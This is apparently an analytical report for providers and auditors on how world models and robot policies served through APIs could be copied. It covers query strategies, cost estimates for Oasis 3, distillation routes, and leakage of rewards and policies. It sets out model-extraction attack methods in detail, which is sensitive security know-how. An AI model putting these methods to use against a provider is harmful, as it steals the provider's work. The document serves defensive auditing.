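A fixed policy causes a subtler problem. Suppose a customer's controller always calculates the action from the state as a = Kx, where K is another fixed matrix. Every transition then satisfies xₜ₊₁ = (A + BK)xₜ, and no amount of this data separates A from B. The copy predicts the arm perfectly under that controller but may be badly wrong under any other. Someone who wants to turn ordinary robotics logs into a copy therefore has to add random changes to the actions. An auditor should test the copy with a different policy, since a test with the original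 one wouldn't reveal the fault.

Other gaps come from the rollout's starting state. Suppose the sixth joint swings freely and nothing else in the system affects it. If the joint is hanging still when the rollout starts, it stays still throughout, and the data contain no information about how it would swing. Shakouri and colleagues prove that no choice of actions can identify the full dynamics from such a start. A reset can fill this gap because it lets the attacker start a rollout with the joint already moving.

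If the API lets the caller set the full state, the attacker can recover both A and B with sixteen one-step calls instead of a long rollout, even for a system that the actions cannot fully control. When one state variable is set to 1 and everything else to zero, the next state is a column of A. Doing the same with one action gives a column of B.

### From equations to attacks on APIs

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this kind of algebra to attack commercial prediction services. One target was logistic regression, which multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. That conversion is reversible, so each probability gives one linear equation, and d + 1 suitable queries reveal the d weights and the constant. The attack needed 41 queries on average, which would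 have cost less than $0.10 on Google's platform. The researchers tested it on models they had trained themselves, not on other people's.

They also attacked a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns. No formula solves the resulting equations, so they used ordinary machine learning, training the copy on the target's answers by adjusting its weights little by little to reduce the mismatch. This method can settle on the wrong solution. The copy agreed with the target on 94.3 per cent of random inputs with half as many queries as unknowns, and on 99.99 per cent with five times as many queries as unknowns.

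### Noise, nonlinearity and hidden state

If the API samples its predictions, the same state and action can lead to different next states. Sixteen transitions still give a solution for the arm, but that solution fits the noise along with the dynamics. The attacker has to collect many more transitions and choose the A and B with the smallest total squared error. The error in those estimates is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of transitions, so each further correct decimal place takes about 100 times as many.

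Resets help with unstable systems too, because small disturbances grow and a long rollout soon leaves any useful range. Zheng and Li (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems Using Multiple Trajectories*, show that many separate rollouts can identify both stable and unstable systems. Their results suggest that random disturbances at each step make unstable systems harder to estimate.

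Because the dynamics are nonlinear, no single A and B hold everywhere. An arm responds differently when it is stretched out than when it is folded, and its dynamics change abruptly when the fingers touch a block. Sixteen transitions around one posture describe the arm only near that posture, and data from empty air don't show the effect of contact. The attacker therefore has to find the places where behaviour changes. Tramèr and colleagues did this for decision trees, which sort inputs by thresholds. They varied one input at a time until the output changed. The same search would work on a grasp. If the grasp succeeds at one gripper position and fails 64 millimetres away, halving the interval six times locates the boundary to within a millimetre, provided the model's predictions are consistent.

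Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker can still solve directly for the weights of a nonlinear network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The network's output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. The attacker finds the creases by moving along a straight line through the space of inputs, and the change of slope at each one reveals the weights going into one unit, apart from their sign. Further steps settle the signs and solve for the last layer. But the attack relies on raw outputs as 64-bit numbers. Compression and coarse colour values in ordinary video would hide such small changes of slope, so the attack poses little threat to a provider that returns only frames. A provider that returns full-precision hidden states would be more exposed, though a large world model has many layers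 and the attack handles only one hidden layer.

If the API returns the six joint angles but not the speeds, one observation no longer determines what happens next, although two in a row may. *The shortest experiment for linear system identification* (Camlibel, van Waarde and Rapisarda, 2024) gives a formula for the shortest rollout that identifies such a system. For a noiseless arm whose state can be determined from two observations, the minimum is 26 steps instead of 16 if the attacker knows that there are 12 state variables. If the attacker knows only that there are at most 20, the minimum rises to 66, because the data must also rule out larger systems. The attacker recovers the matrices only up to a change of coordinates, which doesn't affect the copy's predictions.

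When there is noise, the attacker can first estimate how strongly an action affects the output one, two or three steps later, and then reconstruct the matrices from those estimates. According to *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory* (2018), small errors in the estimates cause only modest errors in the matrices.

Hidden state can also make a model hard to copy however much data the attacker has. Hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step, are in general computationally hard to learn from random samples. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) proved that learning becomes feasible for a class of systems that includes these models if the learner can submit any history and receive a sampled continuation. Their algorithm finds a small set of histories whose futures, in weighted combination,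 reproduce the future of every other history, so the copy only has to keep track of the weights. The algorithm corrects the weights at every step to prevent errors from growing exponentially with the length of the sequence.

The theorem covers sequences without actions and gives little indication of what copying a video model would take in practice. It does suggest that an API reveals more when callers can supply their own opening clip than when they have to pick from a library of scenes.

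### Training a neural copy

To copy a neural world model, the attacker trains a second network on its rollouts. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes the general extraction procedure, in which the attacker collects or invents inputs, queries the target, trains a copy on the answers and tests it on held-out queries. For a world model, each record contains a starting point, the actions and the observations returned. The attacker should hold out whole rollouts for testing, because neighbouring frames look so alike that a random split of frames would make the copy seem better than it is.

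The copy learns to predict the next observation o from the history and the actions. A standard training objective is to minimise

L(φ) = −(1/M) Σ log q(oₜ₊₁ | o₀, …, oₜ, a₀, …, aₜ; φ)

where φ stands for the copy's weights, q is the probability that the copy gives to the observation the API returned, and the sum runs over all M collected transitions. The loss falls as the copy gives higher probability to the served model's actual answers.

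If the copy makes a single best guess, the attacker can minimise the squared error instead, as in the linear case. This works badly for video when the future is uncertain. If the block slips in a fifth of rollouts, the guess with the smallest squared error is a blurred average of a held block and a dropped one. Many video models therefore use diffusion, which generates a frame by removing noise from it in stages. To train such a copy, the attacker mixes a returned frame f with random noise ε to get (1 − s)f + sε, where s is between 0 and 1. The network receives this mixture along with s, the history and the actions, and learns to predict ε − f. This training requires only the returned frames and the actions.

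During training, the copy makes every prediction from frames that the API returned, so it never learns to recover from its own errors. Running it on its own predictions from the held-out starts shows the resulting drift.

One remedy is to add noise to the history frames during training, so that the copy learns to continue from imperfect ones. Another is to train the copy on its own rollouts, but Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout-Marginal Distillation for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation* that a flawed, generated history has no true continuation to learn from. An API that accepts a video clip as its starting point could supply one. The attacker would upload a few seconds of the copy's drifted video, request a continuation under the next actions, and add the resulting video to the training data. This helps only if the served model itself continues well from flawed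 frames, which an auditor can check by uploading some.

### Choosing the next queries

After the first round, the attacker can train several copies on the same rollouts, each with different random starting weights, and run them all on thousands of candidate starts and action sequences without calling the API. The attacker then queries the API on cases where the copies disagree, such as when one predicts a firm grasp and another a dropped block, because the collected data don't determine the outcome there. Another query where the copies agree would probably add little. The comparison should use predicted probabilities rather than single samples, since copies that all give the block a 20 per cent chance of slipping will still produce different sampled videos.

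Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a clothing-image classifier on its answers to its own training images, changing only the random choices made in training. When all of these choices differed from the original's, the copies matched it on 93.4 per cent of test images but only 60.2 per cent of random inputs. Using the original's starting weights and data order raised the test figure only to 93.7 per cent. Training can therefore make a copy differ from the original even when both use the same images. The percentages won't carry over to video, but an auditor should still train several copies, because a single run could be unusually good or bad.

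Recent surveys treat this kind of feedback as a standard part of extraction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who use earlier answers to design more informative queries, and lists work on reinforcement learning and diffusion models as well as classifiers. An attacker without suitable data can train a generator to produce informative inputs. For a robotics API, this would mean generating pictures of workbenches instead of photographing them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) treats data-free extraction as a separate category, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the generator approach to work from 2021. *Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes a defence that exploits the attacker's need for efficient queries.

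### What knowledge of the design saves

Many world models compress each frame into a shorter list of numbers, or into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, before making predictions. An attacker who has the same tokenizer can convert the returned video into nearly the same form and train only the part that predicts how the video changes, without building an encoder and decoder from scratch. The match is imperfect because the API returns video that has been decoded and then compressed.

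This knowledge is often easy to get. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni et al., 2026) describes interactive models built on public video models such as Wan 2.2, whose weights anyone can download. If a provider builds on one of these, attackers can start from the same public model, which is closer to the provider's model than an unrelated one would be.

An attacker can extract a model even if the copy has a different architecture. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) notes that attackers who train a copy do not always need to know the target's architecture, though earlier work found that knowing it raises fidelity. The architecture may also be easy to guess. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that extraction gets easier as commercial language models settle on the transformer, a standard network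 design.

Training a copy partly on images or footage without answers from the target can also save queries. On photographs of house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy on 250 answers from the target plus the remaining images without answers, and it reached 95.8 per cent accuracy. A copy trained on answers alone reached 94.3 per cent with 4,000 answers. For a world model, the equivalent would be robot footage with no record of the commands. A copy could learn from this footage how grippers and blocks look and move, then use the paid rollouts to learn what each command does. Nobody appears to have measured how many rollouts this would save.

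### What permitted distillation can use

Developers of interactive video models routinely distil a slow model, the teacher, into a fast one, the student. They can feed the student's output into the teacher and read internal results that a customer never receives. A common technique is distribution matching distillation. The student generates a video, and the developer adds noise to it and passes the noisy video through the teacher to get a score. The score is the direction in which a small change would make the noisy video more probable. A second network, the critic, gives the corresponding score for the student's typical output. The developer uses the difference between the two scores to adjust the student.

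In *Causal Self Forcing* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the teacher only scores the student's attempts and never generates video for the student to imitate. Before scoring, the developers add heavy noise to the attempts, which hides most of the errors in earlier frames. The teacher, critic and student also start from the same saved weights. A customer who sees only frames has plenty of the teacher's videos but no scores and no shared weights.

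Because of that difference, several methods from 2026 cannot use the served model as the teacher. The descriptions of the last four come from Gao and colleagues.

| Method | What the student needs from the teacher |
|---|---|
| Causal Self Forcing | Scores for noisy student rollouts; shared starting weights |
| Rollout-Marginal Distillation | Scores for short chunks, from a specially adapted teacher |
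| Context-Matched Distillation | Scores that take account of the student's own earlier frames |
| Causal Forcing | The teacher's path from noise to finished video, then scores |
| Causal-rCM | Scores in its second stage |
| OPSD-V | Guidance from a teacher given a cleaner memory of earlier frames |

An attacker could still use the same methods with a different teacher. They could adapt a public video model to the collected rollouts, which requires only frames and actions. They would have full access to the adapted model's scores and weights, and could then distil it into a faster one. This second stage doesn't use the served model, so the provider couldn't see or limit it. An audit that assumes the attacker has unlimited computing power should include this route.

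The second stage may improve the video. On a benchmark for world models, Ou and colleagues' student scored 75.7, compared with 69.6 for its teacher, partly because the student did not inherit the teacher's drift over long rollouts. This improvement would help a rival who wanted to sell the copy as a product. But if the served model drifts in the same way, the improved copy would match it less closely, so someone using the copy to find the served model's mistakes might do better to skip the second stage.

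## Estimating how many queries a copy needs and what they cost

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many queries it takes to copy a commercial world model, so a provider has to estimate the number. Probability theory gives a number for a world small enough to list in full, but for sequence models with hidden state, theory describes only how the number grows. For video, the closest evidence is the amount of recorded gameplay that developers have used to build neural simulators of games.

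### A world small enough to list

Suppose a world model predicts where a block ends up on a ten-by-ten grid after one of four pushes. It has S = 100 states and A = 4 actions, and each API call returns one randomly sampled next state. The attacker calls the API N times for each state-action pair and counts how often each next state comes up.

If a next state has a true probability p, the attacker's estimate of it has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), and the average size of the error can't exceed that. The sum of these errors over all S next states is largest when every state is equally likely, and even then it stays below √(S/N). Total variation distance is half the sum, so

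expected total variation ≤ ½ √(S/N)

To keep this below a target ε, the attacker needs N = S/(4ε²) samples for each pair. There are S × A pairs, so the total is S²A/(4ε²) transitions. The number of states is squared because a world with more states has more distributions to estimate and more possible outcomes in each.

With a target of 0.05, N is 100/(4 × 0.0025), or 10,000 samples per pair. The grid has 400 pairs, so the total is 4 million transitions. A target of 0.01 would take 25 times as many, or 100 million. These targets are averages, so some pairs will have larger distances. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound on how far such estimates stray, implies that after 4 million transitions all 400 distances are below about 0.07 with 95 per cent probability.

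The calculation allows for a push that might send the block to any cell on the grid, far more randomness than most real dynamics have. The total falls quickly when the attacker's problem is easier.

| Situation | Samples per pair | Total transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 100 cells can come next | 10,000 | 4 million |
| Only three cells can come next | 300 | 120,000 |
| The attacker wants only the average of one fixed score between 0 and 1 | 100 | 40,000 |
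| The outcome never varies, and the attacker knows this | 1 | 400 |

The third row might apply to an attacker who only wants to know how close each push brings the block to a bowl. They don't need the whole distribution, so the calculation doesn't include the number of cells. If an API returned all 100 probabilities with each answer, the last row would apply to every attacker.

The method is reliable for board games and other small discrete simulators, but not for anything larger. If the robot arm's 12 state variables each had ten levels, there would be a trillion states, and with four actions the formula would give about 4 × 10²⁶ transitions. A noiseless linear arm with the same 12 variables needs only 16 transitions. The formula gives a much higher number because it assumes that a transition from one state gives no information about any other, whereas in the linear arm every transition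 helps to determine the same two matrices. A neural copy of a video model falls between these cases, and the formula can't be used to work out where. It can still be used to estimate how much more data is needed for extra accuracy when random variation is the main source of error, since halving the error then takes four times as much data.

### When the attacker has to walk there

The figure of 4 million also holds only if the attacker can set the block's position freely. Otherwise the attacker has to push the block to each cell before trying anything there, and a few hard-to-reach cells can account for most of the queries.

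Suppose the block reaches one corner only by a rare bounce, on about one step in 10,000, whatever the attacker does. Collecting 10,000 samples of each of the four pushes from that corner takes 40,000 visits, or about 400 million steps, which is a hundred times the original budget for the whole grid. An attacker could sensibly ignore the corner because ordinary rollouts almost never go there, unless they are looking for rare failures to exploit.

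How hard a cell is to reach depends less on its distance from the start than on whether outcomes are random. Suppose that a cell lies behind ten correct pushes in a row, and that any mistake sends the block back to the start. Random pushes would reach the cell about once in a million attempts. But if the outcomes don't vary, an attacker who records which push led somewhere new at each stage needs at most 40 attempts to find the route. After that, each visit takes ten steps.

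Oasis 3, a commercial driving simulator that the start-up Decart released in June 2026, has an API that does not let customers set the state freely. According to Decart's *Oasis 3 Preview Realtime*, the customer describes a scene in words and then sends throttle and steering commands. Each call takes exactly four pairs of commands and returns four frames from each of three cameras. A new prompt starts a new rollout. Decart's *Oasis3 API Onboarding* describes starting from an image as a future feature.

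The text prompt partly makes up for this, because an attacker who wants snow can ask for it instead of driving until the weather changes. But a prompt can't set the exact speed of an oncoming truck, so an attacker who needs that truck at a particular distance has to keep generating scenes until one roughly matches.

### Sequences with hidden state

The attacker can see the whole state on the grid. When part of the state is hidden, the closest theoretical result is Liu and Moitra's theorem, which covers low-rank sequence models.

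Suppose a gripper is either holding a block or has dropped it, and an unreliable sensor reports "full" or "empty" at each of 30 steps. After 15 readings there are 32,768 possible histories and the same number of possible futures, so a table of the probability of every future after every history would have over a billion entries. But a history affects the future only through the chance that the gripper is still holding the block. If each column holds the probabilities for one history, every column is a weighted mixture of two columns, one for a gripper that is certainly holding the block and one for a gripper that has certainly dropped it, so the table has rank 2. A model is low-rank if the rank of this table is small at every point where the sequence can be split into history and future. A hidden Markov model with S hidden states never has a rank above S.

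Low rank lets Liu and Moitra's attacker, who can submit any history, predict what follows every other history from only a few reference histories. Suppose the gripper has a 90 per cent chance of holding the block after one reference history and a 10 per cent chance after another. If the chance after a third history is 70 per cent, the probabilities of what follows it are three quarters of the first reference's plus one quarter of the second's. If the chances after the two references were instead 52 and 48 per cent, predicting what follows a history with a 90 per cent chance would take 10.5 times the first reference's probabilities minus 9.5 times the second's, and any error in measuring them would grow about tenfold. The algorithm therefore looks for references that keep these weights small.

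To produce a sequence, the copy mixes the references' predictions for the next reading, samples a reading from the mixture, and computes new weights for the next step. Solving an optimisation problem keeps errors from multiplying by moving the estimate to the closest one that satisfies the required constraints. Liu and Moitra measure closeness by relative entropy, because correcting under that measure shrinks errors in a way that correcting under total variation does not. An earlier algorithm by Kakade and colleagues worked only for low-rank models that met an additional condition, which the new algorithm does not need.

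The number of queries is polynomial in the rank, the number of possible symbols, the sequence length and the inverse of the permitted error. This error is the total variation distance for whole sequences, which is stricter than one-step error. Once the attacker has the copy, they can generate more sequences without further queries.

A polynomial number of queries can still be enormous. If the rank is 100, a method that needs the square of the rank takes 10,000 queries, and one that needs the tenth power takes 10²⁰. The theorem doesn't establish which figure is closer to the actual number, so a provider can't use it to set a query budget.

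Video also fits the theorem's conditions poorly. Decart's chief executive, Dean Leitersdorf, told TechCrunch that each Oasis 3 frame takes roughly 8,000 tokens. At 22 frames a second, a ten-second rollout is about 1.8 million tokens. The rank is unknown and could be huge, since a scene with 20 objects that can each be in ten places has 10²⁰ arrangements. Oasis 3 starts from a text prompt, but the theorem requires an API that accepts any history of tokens.

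The theorem doesn't include actions, but an attacker could choose them at random and treat them as part of the sequence, provided the combined sequence had low rank. The guarantee would then apply only to the average over random actions. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a million ten-step plans, so the copy could be badly wrong about any one of them and still meet the guarantee.

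### Simulators trained on recorded play

One version of DIAMOND, a 2024 video world model from researchers in Geneva, Edinburgh and at Microsoft, simulates the shooting game Counter-Strike. The team trained it on about 5 million frames, or 87 hours, of people playing a single map. Training took about 12 days on one consumer graphics card. The simulation is playable, with recognisable walls, weapons and movement, but it becomes unreliable in parts of the map where the recorded players seldom went. It also lets a player jump again in mid-air, which the real game doesn't allow.

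GameNGen, from researchers at Google, simulates the older game Doom. They trained an agent to play, recorded about 900 million frames, and used them to adapt Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Training processed about 90 million examples. Human raters comparing clips of the simulation and the real game identified the real one 58 per cent of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60 per cent for 3.2-second clips, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is impressive for a few seconds of play, but the test doesn't measure whether the simulation stays faithful to the game over several minutes.

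Both teams copied games rather than a model behind an API. The games had fixed rules, and the teams had clean recordings of the screen and the controls. Copying a commercial world model could take more data than they used, because their 87 hours of Counter-Strike covered one map, while Oasis 3 generates streets from any prompt. Oasis 3 also returns about 28 times as many pixels per time step, across three cameras, as DIAMOND's Counter-Strike model.

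The same figures could be too high for a narrower attack. An attacker may care only about motorway driving, may start from a public world model that already handles roads and cars, and can choose actions where the copy is weakest. GameNGen's 90 million examples reflect how long the researchers chose to train, and fewer might have given nearly the same quality. Tens to about a thousand hours is therefore a sensible range for a first test, though the number needed could be higher or lower.

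### From hours to dollars

Oasis 3 costs $0.02 per second, with separate terms for large companies, according to TechCrunch's *Decart's new world model can simulate hours of photorealistic driving*. Decart's *Pricing* lists the same rate for real-time use of Lucy 2.1, which belongs to the model family that Decart built Oasis 3 on. Decart charges for its real-time models by the second of active generation, with no minimum spend.

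At that rate, an hour costs $72 and 100 hours cost $7,200. Decart's *Introducing Oasis 3* gives a speed of 22 frames a second, so 100 hours contain 7.92 million time steps, each with three camera images. That is 1,100 time steps per dollar.

| Amount of data | Generation time | Cost at $0.02 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million transitions, as for the grid | 51 hours | $3,600 |
| As much play as DIAMOND's Counter-Strike model | 87 hours | $6,300 |
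| A round 100 hours | 100 hours | $7,200 |
| As many frames as GameNGen's training examples | 1,140 hours | $82,000 |

The table shows what different amounts of data would cost, but even the largest may not be enough to copy Oasis 3. Prices also vary widely between services. At Genie 4's rate of about $6.05 a minute, 100 hours would cost $36,300, and daily request caps would spread the collection over days or weeks.

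Some of the hours an attacker pays for will be of little use. TechCrunch's reporter asked for a New York street and got a convincing one, but it turned into a generic Western city as the drive went on. When the reporter turned back, the first intersection was gone. The car also passed through other cars. Decart says the model corrects drift during long sessions, which differs from the reporter's experience. An attacker who wants realistic driving would do better with many short rollouts than a few long ones, and per-second billing means the same total time costs the same either way. 100 hours would allow 36,000 ten-second rollouts, each with a different opening. An attacker who wants to reproduce Oasis 3's mistakes would also need some of the long, degraded sessions.

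The attacker also has to pay for held-out rollouts to test the copy, for failed attempts and for training. Measuring a slip chance to within one percentage point takes 1,600 repeats, which would cost $320 for a single ten-second action sequence if another API at the same price allowed identical starts. Decart may offer large volume discounts, but an attacker might prefer not to write to the company to ask for them.

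If 100 hours were enough for a copy, the price of a few thousand dollars would deter hardly anyone. Price becomes a serious obstacle only at much larger scales. A million hours of Oasis 3 would cost $72 million at the list price. Leitersdorf told TechCrunch that Decart had spent "drastically less" than $100 million in its lifetime, so a rival with $72 million might do better to build its own model.

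The June price may not last. Amazon has agreed to take on Decart's technical staff and buy its optimisation software, but the deal excludes Oasis 3 and Decart's other models (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*). The deal still needs regulatory clearance (Dina, 2026, *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*). Decart attributes its low running costs to the software Amazon is buying, so it is worth checking the current price and whether the service is still available before using these figures.

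### The claim of 80 per cent from a few thousand queries

Parmar gives a far lower figure than any of these estimates, writing that an attacker can replicate a dynamics model with about 80 per cent fidelity using "just a few thousand queries". If a query means one call to Oasis 3, 3,000 queries would return 12,000 time steps, or about nine minutes of driving, for $11. If it means a 30-step rollout, 3,000 queries would cost about $82.

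Parmar's only citation for the figure is *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, which covers language models, not world models. Neither its review of attacks nor its discussion of metrics gives an 80 per cent result or a count of a few thousand queries. It does describe several successful attempts to copy language models through their APIs. It also reports that early methods needed millions of queries and that newer ones choose their prompts more efficiently, but this doesn't show how many rollouts it takes to copy a world model's dynamics.

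Parmar also doesn't define fidelity for this figure, and 80 per cent could describe very different copies. Suppose fidelity means how often the copy predicts the right next state. If the errors were independent and the copy never recovered from one, only about 11 per cent of ten-step rollouts would be right at every step. If fidelity means agreement with the served model on whether a grasp succeeds, and the served model predicts success in 80 per cent of cases, a copy could reach that score by always answering "success".

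A few thousand queries is a more plausible budget for image classifiers. Oliynyk and colleagues attacked classifiers that sort small pictures into ten categories, using 1,000 to 45,000 queries and receiving only the chosen label for each. Even their attacker with no real images was effective with fewer queries than the target had training images. A world model, though, has to predict how a whole scene changes after each action, not just pick a category. Their results make Parmar's figure worth testing, but a provider shouldn't use that figure as an estimate.

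### Measuring the curve

A provider can replace most of this guesswork with a small experiment on its own model. It trains one copy on 10 hours of rollouts and another on 40, then compares their errors on the same held-out starts. If the error falls from 0.20 to 0.10, four times the data has halved it, as in the grid calculation. If that trend continues, an error of 0.05 will take 160 hours, or $11,520 at Oasis 3's price. If the error falls only to 0.15 and continues at that rate, an attacker would need about 8,000 hours and more than half a million dollars to reach 0.05.

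Two points are too few to trust a forecast that far ahead, so the provider should add a third and a fourth and train several copies at each. The curve may also flatten if the served model's mistakes are hard to copy or the copy's network is too small to benefit from more rollouts. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, attackers whose data were simpler than the target's tended to overestimate their success. An attacker who trained and tested only on empty motorways could make the same mistake, so the provider should test the copies on the full range of scenes its customers use.

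## What rollouts reveal about the policy, the reward and the training data

A customer who uses rollouts to copy the dynamics may also learn how the provider's own robots behave, what the provider rewards them for, and whose homes or workplaces appear in the training data. The evidence on copying policies comes from simple games, and most of the evidence on private data comes from robot policies and video generators. Only two of the studies below are about world models, and neither measured how much an attacker could extract from one.

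What an attacker can learn about the policy depends mainly on what the API returns.

| The API returns… | The attacker also needs… | What this gives away about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| actions | the kinds of scene the policy normally meets | its choices |
| a value for each action | nothing | its likely choice in each state queried |
| rewards, or one value per state | transitions from the API or a copy, and a planner | how to do the same job, perhaps in a different way |
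| video with other agents in it | a way to work out their actions from the video | how those agents behave |
| video with no agents in it | a guess at the reward | very little |

### Imitating the actions

If an API returns actions, as NVIDIA's policy mode does, the attacker can record each situation and the action the policy chose, then train a second policy to make the same choices. This is imitation learning, which engineers normally use to teach robots from human demonstrations.

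Behzadan and Hsu (2019) described an early attack of this kind in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*. They trained three agents with different algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO2) on CartPole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. They then recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 transitions of each agent's play. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, so the smallest recording held about two good episodes. The imitating agent trained first on the recording and then in its own copy of the game, where it could also see the reward. Few customers of a commercial API would have that much access. The imitators were not yet expert players when training stopped, but they were good enough for planning attacks on the originals, which was the standard Behzadan and Hsu used to judge them.

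In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020), the attacker knows less about the target. They can run it in its usual environment and see its actions, but not the probability of each action or the algorithm used to train it. The attacker first guesses the algorithm. Chen and colleagues trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms, recorded 50 action sequences from every agent, and trained a recurrent network to identify the algorithm from 200 consecutive actions. In CartPole, the network's accuracy averaged 82 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and ranged from 54 to 99 per cent depending on the algorithm.

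In the second step, imitation, the copy plays the game while another network is trained to distinguish its play from the target's. Training continues until the two are hard to tell apart. For a PPO agent in CartPole, the copy and the target had nearly the same action probabilities in 97 per cent of states (a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.05, where 0 means identical distributions). An agent trained from scratch with the same algorithm often behaved quite differently, so the match came from the imitation and not just from playing the same game. Guessing the algorithm correctly also mattered. When Chen and colleagues used a PPO copy to imitate an agent trained with another algorithm, ACER, the copy never reached the target's reward.

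Chen and colleagues copied agents that play CartPole and the video game Pong, but measured how closely the copies matched their targets only in CartPole. They copied the Pong agents in order to attack the originals. They report the effort in rounds of training, usually a couple, which can't be converted into a number of queries. Some of the targets had watermarks, which are set responses that the owner had trained them to give in five states that never occur in normal play. The copies scored as well as these targets in normal play but did not reproduce the watermark responses.

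Nobody appears to have published a comparable attempt on a large robot policy behind an API. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on foundation models (large models trained on broad data). The main attacks it lists on the models themselves include poisoned training data, misleading instructions and altered images, but not policy copying. It leaves world models out of the main review because their security and privacy remain "largely underexplored".

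CartPole is a poor guide to how many queries copying a robot policy would take. Its state is four numbers and its agent chooses between two actions, so each answer carries at most one bit. A robot policy works from camera images, so there are far more situations to cover, but each answer also carries more information. One of NVIDIA's specialist policies returns 256 numbers per call. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more. An API that offers both a world model and a policy should make copying the policy easier, because the attacker can run the copy inside the served model and ask for the owner's action wherever the copy goes wrong.

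### Planning with rewards and values

An attacker may not need to see any actions. Some agents work by estimating, for each available action, the total reward that would follow, and then taking the action with the highest estimate. In Chen and colleagues' notation the policy is

π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. If an API returned 0.90 for closing the gripper, 0.81 for waiting and 0.20 for raising the arm, the attacker would know that such an agent closes the gripper.

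If the API returns one value per state, the attacker has to look one step ahead to choose an action. Suppose neither closing nor waiting earns an immediate reward, closing leads to a state worth 0.95, and waiting leads to one worth 0.90. With a discount of 0.9, closing is worth 0.855 and waiting 0.81, so the attacker closes. This comparison takes one transition for each action, or several if outcomes vary. The attacker's choice may differ from the owner's. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, if the values describe an imperfect policy, choosing actions this way gives a policy at least as good, so the attacker could end up with a better policy than the original.

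If the API returns only rewards, the attacker has more work to do, such as searching for high-scoring action sequences in the copy or training a policy there. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) cites Dreamer and MuZero as evidence that an agent can learn without acting in the real environment, so this approach is practical if the copy is good enough.

The resulting policy would not necessarily resemble the owner's. Two policies with the same reward can both put the block in the bowl while one approaches from the left and the other from the right. Chen and colleagues showed that such differences can be large even between agents trained from scratch on the same game with the same reward and algorithm. This may not matter to a rival who wants a robot that does the job, but someone who wants to predict where the owner's robot will move its arm next would learn much more from recorded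 actions than from the rewards.

The rewards can also be valuable in themselves. Suppose an attacker sends two action sequences that both put the block in the bowl, the second at twice the speed, and gets total rewards of 1.0 and 0.7. If nothing else differs, the owner penalises fast movement, here by 0.3. More such pairs would show whether the owner also penalises hard grips, wasted motion or passing close to a person. A rival would otherwise have to work out those penalties by trial and error.

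### Value without dynamics, and dynamics without reward

A model that predicts only value may reveal much of the policy but little of the dynamics. With a discount of 0.9, a value of 0.81 could mean a certain reward of 1 two steps from now, or an 81 per cent chance of the same reward immediately. The value could also be the same whether a block is on the left of the bench or the right. An attacker who sees only the value can't distinguish these cases, or the many different sets of dynamics that would produce it. But if the API returns a value for each action, the attacker can rank the actions, which is enough to choose one, whatever the scene looks like. This argument rests on the definitions rather than on an experiment, and it assumes a single reward. Values for many different goals would narrow down the dynamics.

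The reverse case is an API that returns accurate video of the arm and the block but no reward. Three owners could use the same world model even if one wanted the block in the bowl, another wanted it on top of a second block, and a third was testing how to push it off the table.

Even a perfect copy of the dynamics doesn't rule out any policy, because every policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for doing what it would do and 0 for doing anything else, whatever the dynamics are. In practice, an attacker can make a sensible guess at the reward. For example, a company that sells warehouse robots probably rewards them for picking up parcels and penalises them for dropping any. That guess would get the broad aim right but might well miss the penalties that make the robot behave in its particular way.

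### Agents inside the video

A provider that returns neither actions nor rewards may still reveal a policy if there are other agents in the scene. *COMBAT* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model on about seven hours of the fighting game Tekken 3. The model received the first player's button presses but never the second player's. It still generated a second player who blocked, hit back and strung moves together, because predicting the next frame also meant predicting what the opponent would do.

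The generated opponent's behavior roughly matched the original's. People counted the punches and kicks in generated and original clips. After 2,000 training steps, the generated opponent attacked 1.79 times as often as the original, and its ratio of punches to kicks was 1.47 times the original's. An earlier version had almost the same ratio as the original but attacked nearly four times as often. Agarwal and colleagues also found that distilling the model for real-time play made the opponent less responsive and less likely to attack. A provider that serves a fast, distilled version may therefore reveal less about the recorded players than one that serves the slower model.

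Rollouts leak the behaviour of whoever appeared in the training recordings. The other cars in Oasis 3 presumably behave like the traffic in Decart's training videos, which doesn't reveal any driving policy Decart may have trained. But if a warehouse company trained a world model on footage of its own robots, the robots in the generated scenes would probably move much as they do under the company's policy. An attacker could steer one robot into another's path, watch how the second reacts, and use an inverse-dynamics model to infer its actions from the video. Agarwal and colleagues did not try to recover a policy from their rollouts, so how well this would work is a guess.

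A world model tends to be more reliable in situations that were common in its training data. The policy that collected the data determined which situations were common, so differences in reliability give a fainter hint about that policy. DIAMOND's Counter-Strike simulation, for example, was worst in the parts of the map that the recorded players seldom visited. If a robot model's predictions are steady when the gripper approaches from the left and erratic when it approaches from the right, the owner's robots may usually have approached from the left.

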